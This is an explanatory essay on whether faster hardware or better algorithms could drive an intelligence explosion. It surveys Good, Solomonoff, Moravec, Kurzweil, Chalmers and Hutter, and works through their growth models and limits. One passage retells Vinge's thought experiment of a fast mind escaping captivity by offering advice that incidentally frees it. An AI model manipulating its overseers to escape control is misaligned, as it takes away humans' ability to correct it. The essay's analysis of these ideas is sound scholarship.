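# Whether faster thinking or better algorithms could cause an intelligence explosion

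## What an intelligence explosion is and the two routes to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then take over the research, so that progress speeds up with each round. For decades, mostly mathematicians and philosophers discussed the idea, but AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and economists have begun to ask how strong that feedback is. The process might start in either of two ways, by running a machine's thinking faster or by finding better algorithms, which here means better methods of getting intelligence out of the same hardware.

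### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) starts from a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Then it goes like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at that too.
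2. It can therefore design a better machine than people can.
3. The new machine is a better designer again, and so on.

Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good only implies that the process would repeat. His argument needs this repetition because an explosion takes a long chain of better machines, not just one.

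Good had made the case before. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine costing perhaps $100 million was put to work designing a better one. He was a little less certain in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he argued that engineers who could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard could match that of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, show it how it was built, and set it to work on a successor that was bigger and far cheaper for what it could do. Good allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and remain merely useful for jobs like translation and information retrieval, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An associate editor of the book added a note at the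 end of the chapter saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway on them.

Even if each machine can design a better one, Good's argument leaves open how much better the new machine will be and how much work the design will take. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 per cent better, but the problem gets harder for each new designer, so the next gains are 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time. Every machine is smarter than its designer and all three of Good's steps hold, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. For an explosion, each improvement has to more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next.

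Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the question as one of returns on investment, and illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is below one, the activity levels off. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium, and points out that Fermi could calculate in advance when the reactor would go critical, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a mind.

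The philosopher David Chalmers had already named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", and economists have since turned it into a formal condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that the condition can fail if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that more intelligence cannot replace, such as data or chips. Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that rapid progress does not show that gains are compounding, because more money, chips and staff can produce it on their own. The absence of a visible acceleration does not rule out compounding either, since it may start too slowly for anyone to notice.

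### How companies make an AI model

A current AI model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers. *Training* sets those numbers, typically by having the network predict text and then rewarding it for good answers to practice problems. *Experiments* are trial runs researchers use to find out which methods work. *Inference* is running the finished model, whether for customers or the company's own researchers.

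All of this takes *compute*, the field's word for computing power. The research institute Epoch AI counts it in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work that comes before the final training run of the model they release, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research and development compute on final training runs. So an AI that helps with AI research mostly helps with work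 that itself uses a great many chips.

That search yields gains in *algorithmic efficiency*, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The simplest measure Cunningham and colleagues use is the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Users of this measure admit that it is narrow, because predicting text as well as a small, old model is not the same as doing useful work, and methods that help a great deal at one scale may help less at another.

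### Faster thinking and better algorithms

The *speed route* increases intelligence by running the same thinking faster. The *algorithmic route* gets more intelligence from the same hardware through better methods, which include more than training algorithms. The list of software improvements in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also includes enhancements after training, artificial data and better ways of using compute while a model is running.

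If a model runs ten times faster, a program that took it ten hours to write and debug takes one. But it makes the same mistakes, and it still can't solve a problem that it couldn't have solved in any amount of time. A better model running at the original speed on the same chips may solve that problem at the first attempt, because it can find something that the earlier model would have missed however long it ran.

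Speed alone could still have a large effect. If AI systems did all the research, and they and everything they depended on ran ten times faster, they would make a decade of progress in a year. Ord uses this case to show that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. But a single tenfold speed-up would not be an explosion. For speed to cause one, the faster researchers must also make each further speed-up arrive sooner. Good did not expect speed to be enough. In the 1965 paper, he estimated that computers' pulse rate was perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once.

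In practice the two routes cross, because a company can choose how to spend a gain in efficiency. Suppose researchers find a way to get the same answers from a model with a tenth of the computation, and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. It can take the gain as speed and have each answer arrive sooner, up to ten times sooner if the hardware allows. It can run ten times as many copies at the old speed. Or it can build a more capable model that uses all the computation the old one did. (Strictly, algorithmic efficiency as defined above concerns the cost of training a model, and the cost of running one can fall separately, though some methods lower both.)

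Economic models tend to blur these choices on purpose. A common one, which Ord sets out, takes the total amount of AI labour to be the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI:

*AI labour = compute × efficiency*

Doubling either doubles the amount of labour. This avoids having to quantify intelligence, but a model built on it strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Ord treats the result as something like a lower bound, because the AI systems could always put some of their effort into becoming smarter if that were more productive. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that ten times the labour is worth roughly ten times as much to research, and much of the later argument is about whether this is true.

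More hardware would be another way to grow. Yudkowsky lists "larger brains, faster brains, or better mind designs" as things an AI could work on, and larger brains need more chips. Forethought describes two feedback loops for chips, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots make more of them. These loops are slow. Forethought estimates that a new model takes about three months to train, while a new chip factory takes years to build. This is why so much attention goes to the possibility of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software alone drives the growth while the stock of chips stays fixed. Greater speed can come from software or from faster chips, which have to be manufactured.

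### Four patterns of growth

Whether AI progress would explode depends on how its pace changes as capability rises. The table illustrates the possible patterns by showing how long each doubling of capability takes. The figures are made up, and the first doubling always takes a year.

| Pattern | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 12 months | 24 | 36 | 48 | 55 years |
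| Exponential | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| Faster than exponential | 12 months | 6 | 4 | 3 | about 35 months |
| Singular | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | just under 24 months |

In the slowing case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Growth speeds up in both of the remaining rows. In the third row, the doublings get shorter forever, but their total length has no limit, so capability is finite at every date. A hundred doublings there take a little over five years. In the last row, any finite number of doublings takes less than 24 months, and capability would reach infinity at month 24 if the pattern held. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord calls this kind of growth *singular*.

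The kind of growth in the table's third row has received little attention. Most recent models make the rate of progress proportional to some power of current capability. In that equation, any power above one gives singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, so the models allow nothing between exponential and singular growth. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of equation, and that other equally legitimate equations give growth that outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. Early data cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table, because they are identical after two doublings.

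Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity. The usual view is that a singular model might describe part of the growth well, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, before some limit that the model leaves out takes over. Exponential models of population growth also leave out such limits, and people still find them useful.

### What authors mean by the term

Writers define an intelligence explosion differently. In 1962, Good used "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than it ever had. Forethought is similarly loose, and applies the term if feedback makes AI progress "very fast". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when it is faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) are the strictest, and reserve "intelligence explosion"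 for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use *self-sustaining acceleration* for the weaker condition in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. The third row of the table is therefore explosive growth by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' definition but not an intelligence explosion by Cunningham and colleagues', so two people who disagree about whether an explosion is likely may still expect the same course of progress.

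People use *recursive self-improvement*, the usual name for the mechanism, even less consistently. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, others for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others for AI that improves itself with no human help. The most useful definition is the broad one, in which AI contributes to making better AI, whether or not progress accelerates. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has plainly begun, but that does not show whether an explosion will happen. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that even a few generations of AI systems that get better at improving AI would not imply sustained acceleration.

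A measure can reach infinity, and so meet the strict definition of an explosion, without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system stops making them, even if its tasks are routine and it is no cleverer than a person at anything else. The loosest definitions could be met with hardly any feedback, since a large enough budget could make progress very fast. A general economic boom is also different from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains make the world economy double every few months, though none of the copies is smarter than a human.

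Here, an intelligence explosion means a self-reinforcing, accelerating rise in machine intelligence that compresses years of progress into months or less. The explosion can be brief, and intelligence need not grow without limit. A single tenfold speed-up would not qualify if progress then continued at a constant pace.

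## 1965 to 2005: faster machines designing faster machines

Good's argument also didn't address how long a design would take or whether the next would arrive sooner. Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had spent his career studying how machines could learn from data, gave figures for the timing.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the price of computing halves every four years. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for this. If somebody bought enough equally capable machines to match their number, twice as many researchers would be at work, and the price would halve in two years instead of four. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would bring the price down even faster.

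He wrote this as a pair of equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, both human and artificial, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and *R* = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy artificial researchers equivalent to the entire human research community.

*yearly growth of c = R × x*

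*yearly proportional growth of x = 0.173 × c*

At a rate of 0.173, *x* doubles every four years if *c* stays at 1. For any positive spending *R*, the equations imply that *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.6 years away for *R* = 1, 11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would cost $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives the 11-year case. He did not believe in the predicted infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. He instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He compared the effect to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission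 power, lasers and large computers all arriving in a single year.

### The four-year limit

Solomonoff's artificial researchers become more numerous, but no individual one has to think faster. The version that people usually tell is about speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord retells the model with AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes them two years, they then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

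*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

This is the singular pattern of growth, with a first doubling of two years. Every doubling takes the same amount of work, which the researchers experience as two years, but each takes less calendar time than the last.

*Subjective time* is time as a fast mind experiences it. A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. In the series above, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. Twenty doublings multiply the speed by slightly more than a million. The researchers complete the twentieth about two minutes before the four-year mark, and the next one takes a minute.

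Yudkowsky, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a futurist mailing list in November 1996, needed only a few lines for the same argument. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, and it goes to infinity four years after they reach human equivalence. He was answering Robin Hanson, who had suggested that the task of getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that speed could outrun any task, however its difficulty grew, and that all it took was "recursive Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation, by Gordon Moore of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years.)

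In a reply under the same title, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not smartness and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it would double every two subjective years. In a March 2000 letter to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky described himself as one of those who had "half-seriously speculated" that the function goes to infinity.

### How little speed-up is enough

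The series assumes that every generation of machines is twice as fast as the last. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that a much weaker assumption leads to the same result. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace and that each addition multiplies the speed of computers, which gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date.

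Moravec thought the link between knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. When speed was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and no longer reached infinity. When speed was proportional to the square of knowledge, growth reached infinity again, though he had expected it to be tame in that region.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the same equation as most recent models, with growth proportional to a power of current speed. He showed that the closer this power is to one, the longer speed takes to become infinite. If speed starts growing at a rate that would double it every two years, it becomes infinite after about 2.9 years with a power of 2, 29 years with a power of 1.1, and 290 years with a power of 1.01. In the last case, growth would look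 like an ordinary exponential for generations.

Ord makes the result easier to see by putting it in terms of successive machines. Suppose that every design takes the same amount of thinking, two years' worth at the first machine's speed. If the second machine is twice as fast as the first, the third three times and the hundredth a hundred times, the design cycles take 24 months, then 12, 8 and 6. The total grows without limit, so only finitely many machines can be designed in any finite time, about 83 in ten years. But if the second machine is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the hundredth ten thousand times, the cycles take 24 months, then 6, 2.7 and 1.5, and an endless series of them fits into 3.3 years. The dividing line is only just above the slower case. For an endless series to fit into a finite time, the *n*th machine has to be faster than the first by a factor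 of more than *n* × log *n* × log log *n*, and so on through further logarithms.

In the faster case, the proportional gains keep shrinking. The second machine is four times as fast as the first, but the hundredth is only 2 per cent faster than the ninety-ninth. So diminishing gains rule out an explosion only if they shrink so quickly that their total stays finite.

### Fast minds and stronger minds

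None of this mathematics shows that a faster machine is more intelligent, which was Hanson's first objection. Three years before that exchange, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had distinguished speed from intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), using "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs very fast. He thought such a mind could still be dangerous. If people who think a million times more slowly than you locked you in a house, he argued, then over years of your own time you could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set you free. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a millionfold speed-up three weeks contain about 57,000 years of thought.

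Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean something more than a higher clock speed, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what. His example was a dog's mind run very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand numbers. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

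The dog example is a good argument against treating speed as intelligence, but a weaker one against Solomonoff's loop. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do. The one job the loop depends on is chip design, which a dog could not do at any speed but a human-level mind already can. The example does leave open whether chip design will one day run into a problem as far beyond human minds as arithmetic is beyond dogs.

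### Kurzweil's curve

People often group these models with the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued mainly from historical data. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, fits a curve to the price of computing in the twentieth century and extends it into the future. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

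Kurzweil's equations also contain feedback. Knowledge makes computers more powerful, and more powerful computers add to knowledge faster, but this alone produces only exponential growth. To get a faster curve, he either adds spending on computers that itself grows exponentially or assumes that knowledge gains extra value from being connected, as a network does when more people join it. The network version uses an equation that Moravec had used earlier, in which growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil knew that slightly different equations would reach infinity, but he rejected them because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the data fitted the slower curve.

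In Kurzweil's account, the smooth curve that ran through 1950 continues unchanged when machines become as good at research as people. In Solomonoff's model, the curve bends at that point because the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. So a break in the historical trend would undermine Kurzweil's dates without refuting the feedback argument, and a century of smooth data does little to support that argument.

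### What the four-year limit assumes

The speed version depends on research speeding up in proportion to processors. That would happen for a researcher whose whole job is one long calculation, but Eugene Leitl (1996), in the same mailing-list thread, pointed out that the rate at which computers could fetch data from memory was "rising hardly at all". If a program spends a tenth of its time waiting for memory, a processor ten times as fast makes it only about five times as fast, and no processor can make it more than ten times as fast. Solomonoff suspected that assuming proportional gains was instead an underestimate. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with *n* times the computing power would do much more than *n* times the science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to talk to each other. He may well be right about large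 machines, but his argument gives no reason to expect this extra gain from faster processors.

Chips also have to be made. Suppose a 24-month cycle consists of 18 months of design and 6 months of fabrication, and faster thinking shortens only the design. Each cycle still doubles the researchers' speed.

| Cycle | All of it speeds up | 6 months cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months |
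| 2nd | 12 | 15 |
| 3rd | 6 | 10.5 |
| 4th | 3 | 8.25 |
| Ten cycles together | just under 48 months | just under 96 months |

The cycle never falls below 6 months, however fast the researchers become. The infinity at four years disappears, and in its place the pace of progress levels off at four times what it was, with one doubling every six months. This is still fast: speed has risen a thousandfold after eight years and a millionfold after thirteen. The researchers might find ways to fabricate chips more quickly, which would lower the floor, but as long as there is a floor the growth ends up exponential. (Ord proved a general form of this in 2026: growth cannot reach infinity unless the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero.)

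The third assumption is that no doubling takes more work than the one before. If each doubling of speed instead takes one and a half times as much research as the last, and fabrication is again ignored, the cycles take 24 months, 18, 13.5 and so on, and the limit moves from four years to eight. The threshold is twice as much research per doubling, where the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty and every cycle lasts 24 months. If each doubling takes two and a half times as much, the cycles lengthen to 30 months and then 37.5, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

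Hanson had raised that last case in 1996, and Yudkowsky's reply did not refute it. If computers doubled in speed every two subjective years, the researchers might indeed speed up enough to handle many other hard tasks. But the reply assumed that improving the computers would not itself become harder, and sustaining Moore's law has required a growing research effort.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

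Processors were getting faster during this period. A processor works in time with a clock, which ticked 33 million times a second in a good desktop computer of 1990. By the end of 2004 it ticked 3.8 billion times a second, a doubling about every two years. Over the next twenty years, the clock speed of the fastest desktop chips less than doubled.

The reason was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching rises with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage. For decades, shrinking the transistors kept this under control, because smaller transistors could work at lower voltages. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974 that if engineers halve the voltage and the length and width of every transistor, four times as many transistors fit on the chip, and they can run twice as fast without producing more heat in total. By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower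 the voltage further, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrinking and increase in clock rate quadruple the heat a chip produces.

*Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, an essay by a writer trained in electrical engineering, describes Moore's law as "a temporary alignment of multiple improving curves". Kurzweil relied on that alignment in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he attributed the doubling of computing power every 12 months to chips that held twice as many transistors every two years and also ran twice as fast. The gains from speed ended after the mid-2000s, though transistor counts kept growing. By some measures, that growth has since stalled too, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*.

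Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put two processors on a chip, then four, then dozens, so that it could do more things at once. AI companies turned to graphics chips, which contain thousands of simple arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100 has a clock rate below 2 billion ticks a second, lower than that of a desktop processor from 2004, but it has more than 16,000 of these units working in parallel. Leitl had predicted in 1996 that the next jump would come from massive parallelism, and Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine to need it.

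Vinge had listed a levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s among the signs that no singularity was coming. The cause he gave was that engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. The clock-rate stall fits neither his reason nor his description, since total performance kept rising. It does count against the four-year series in its simple form. Parallel hardware speeds up work that a machine can split into pieces, including most of the arithmetic in a neural network, but it does much less for a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before. Solomonoff's original equations hold up better, because they depend on the falling price of computing rather than the speed of any single processor. But they also assume that ten thousand artificial researchers working in parallel would get ten thousand researchers' worth of work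 done.

### Physical limits

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, raised a more general objection in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He accepted that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a time. But he argued that computers can only be so big and so fast, so the process would reach the same limits as ordinary engineering, only a little earlier.

Physics limits how much faster chips can get. In one tick of a 4-gigahertz clock, light travels 7.5 centimetres. If the clock ran a thousand times faster, light would travel less than a tenth of a millimetre per tick, and no signal could cross an ordinary chip in that time. Energy use is another limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from Forethought, estimates that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient.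 It estimates that other technology could allow a roughly three-million-fold improvement before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. (Computers that avoid erasing information might go further.) These estimates concern calculations per unit of energy, and a chip could reach them by doing more calculations at once without completing any single chain of thought sooner.

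Hawkins is right that a machine cannot become infinitely fast, but whether it would reach the limit only a little earlier depends on how far away the limit is. A three-million-fold improvement takes between 21 and 22 doublings, or about 43 years at one doubling every two years. In the four-year series, the same improvement takes less than four years, and even with six months of unavoidable fabrication in every cycle it takes about 14. If the limit were only 200 times the starting speed, the cycle with fabrication would reach it in about seven years, compared with about fifteen at one doubling every two years, and Hawkins's description would be about right.

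## 2008 to 2014: telling speed apart from better algorithms

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil reasoned mainly from the price and speed of computers. Between 2008 and 2014, philosophers and AI researchers focused more on software. They asked whether a faster mind is also a more intelligent one, and how an intelligence explosion would unfold if it came from better software instead of better chips.

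### Chalmers's argument

The most careful version of Good's argument came from David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

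1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040. Each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

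He gives two reasons for step 1. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence with no foresight at all, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. (He admits that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.)

Step 2 depends on how people make the first human-level machine. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation may have the same drawback, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Engineers can improve a learning algorithm, though, or train it for longer. Chalmers calls a method that can be improved in this way "extendible", and expects even emulation would help people find one.

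Step 3 is Good's argument written as a mathematical induction. If the first machine to surpass its creators does so by 10 per cent, and every machine can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same proportion, the machines' intelligence eventually passes any given level. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence, and gains of 10 per cent per generation would reach that in the 49th generation.

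The induction needs the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis need not hold for every machine or forever, and in this example 49 generations of one kind of machine would be enough. The thesis fails if each gain is half the previous one, a case Chalmers raises himself.

If anything, Chalmers expects the gains to grow. He argues that small differences between people lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing came up with the computer, while an average person would have come up with nothing important. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the thesis is about a chain in which every product is a better designer than its maker, and the computer was not a better designer than Turing. Chalmers knew how much his argument depended on it. In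 *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion also depends on the scale used to measure it. If each tenfold rise in intelligence counts as one more point, the 49 generations that multiply intelligence by 100 add only two points, and the explosion looks like steady progress. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with particular abilities. Suppose that better programmers can write programs that are better programmers in turn, and that skill at science rises along with skill at programming. Then both skills explode, and nobody has to define intelligence. This requires the extra assumption that other abilities rise with the self-improving one, which Chalmers finds easier to believe of science than of happiness.

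Chalmers groups the possible obstacles by the part of the argument they would undermine. Human intelligence might be close to a ceiling, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish, which he considers the most serious of these three. Programming skill might also explode without improving other skills. Finally, the process might be stopped by what he calls a defeater, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or machines that do not want successors. He considers unwillingness and deliberate prevention the most likely defeaters. But when he raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent such machines, because another country would then be more likely to build them first.

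Shortages are hard to classify in this scheme because, as Chalmers notes, a lack of resources can either keep a machine from using an ability or mean that it never had the ability. So someone could accept every step of his argument and still expect no explosion, because the chips would run out.

### Two separate explosions

Chalmers uses "speed explosion" for the process in Solomonoff's model, where faster machines design faster machines. He assumes that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, so a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines could design ever more intelligent successors but take just as long over each one, or the same mind could run on ever faster chips without becoming more intelligent.

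Chalmers then combines gains in speed with gains in intelligence. In his example, each machine needs two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this goes on indefinitely. In calendar time, the designs take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years, and speed and intelligence both pass every finite level. Chalmers does not expect physics to allow this, but he thinks the process could push both close to their physical limits.

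His example also shows what each kind of gain contributes. The table gives the time the machines would need to become 100 times as intelligent as the first one.

| What improves in each generation | Time to 100 times the intelligence |
|---|---|
| Speed only | never |
| Intelligence only | 98 years |
| Both, with no limit on speed | just under 4 years |
| Both, with speed stuck at about 1,000 times after ten generations | about 4 years and 1 month |

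Here, whether the machines get there depends on the gains in intelligence, and the gains in speed affect only how long it takes. A limit on speed hardly matters if it is high enough. In the last row, the machines stop getting faster when they are only 2.6 times as intelligent as the first machine, but they still get through the remaining 39 generations in four weeks.

Greater intelligence can also increase speed, because a more intelligent machine may find a better chip design or a program that needs fewer steps. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence diminished, a small rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

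### Would anyone notice?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist at the Australian National University, examines the assumption that speed is not intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, and calls them insiders and the biological humans who watch them outsiders.

Suppose the computers become a thousand times faster and everything in the simulated world speeds up equally. The insiders notice no change within their world, because an hour's conversation still seems to last an hour. If they can see out, the people outside now seem very slow, but no less intelligent. If the speed kept doubling as in the four-year series, the insiders would experience an infinite amount of time before four years had passed outside.

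At first the outsiders notice a great deal, and they can record events inside and replay them slowly. But they fall further behind until their equipment can no longer keep up. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data look like random noise. The insiders therefore never experience an intelligence explosion, and the outsiders soon can't recognise one. Hutter asks in what sense one would have happened at all, and concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

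Whether anybody notices is a poor test of whether intelligence is exploding. Hutter allows that people inside a sped-up society would still make progress at what feels to them like a normal pace. If some of that progress is in designing more intelligent minds, then at a thousand times the speed, an advance that would normally take 500 years takes six months of outside time. So even though speed is not intelligence, speeding up a society that does AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, provided that its research keeps finding improvements and needs nothing from the slower world outside.

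Real AI researchers depend on that world, and Hutter also considers the case where only the mind speeds up. The mind then receives less new information for each hour of its own thought, but it can think longer about each observation, so its decisions should improve until the lack of information limits them. If a chess program with three minutes per move becomes a thousand times faster, it can do 50 hours' worth of its old analysis per move, and opponents who see only its moves would call it a better player.

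How far speed can substitute for intelligence depends on the problem. Suppose a program has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can recognise a correct answer. If it runs a hundred times faster, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem in the time one attempt used to take. If its chance on each attempt is zero, it still fails every time. When there is a fixed deadline and a way to check answers, speed does much of what intelligence does, but only for problems the slower mind would eventually have solved.

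Hutter points out that better software raises the same puzzle. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it is hard to say that the faster one is more intelligent. Much algorithmic progress consists of getting the same answers faster, so his argument would count part of the gains from better algorithms as speed.

Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" if algorithms improve but computing power stays fixed, mainly because limited computing power must limit intelligence. This is true, but the limit might be a long way off. Algorithmic efficiency has improved 700-fold since 2019. Though narrowly measured, this gain suggests that there is more room for improvement on a fixed stock of chips than Hutter implied.

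Intelligence may also have an absolute upper limit. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it between zero and one. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot be built because no computer can carry out its calculations. Hutter compares this to chess, where a perfect strategy exists but would take far too long to compute. A chess program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 of perfection barely moves on this scale, but measured by 1 ÷ (1 − score), it rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and grows without limit as it approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, though he thinks that among closely matched competitors even a tiny lead could decide who survives. He doubts that humans are near the top of the scale but cannot rule it out.

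### Hardware waiting for software

Chalmers believed that AI mainly lacked the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them. If he was right, chips would keep improving while researchers searched. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) worked out the consequences in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. Carl Shulman was at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the future of AI, and Anders Sandberg was at Oxford. They were responding to an argument by Moravec, Solomonoff and others that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI.

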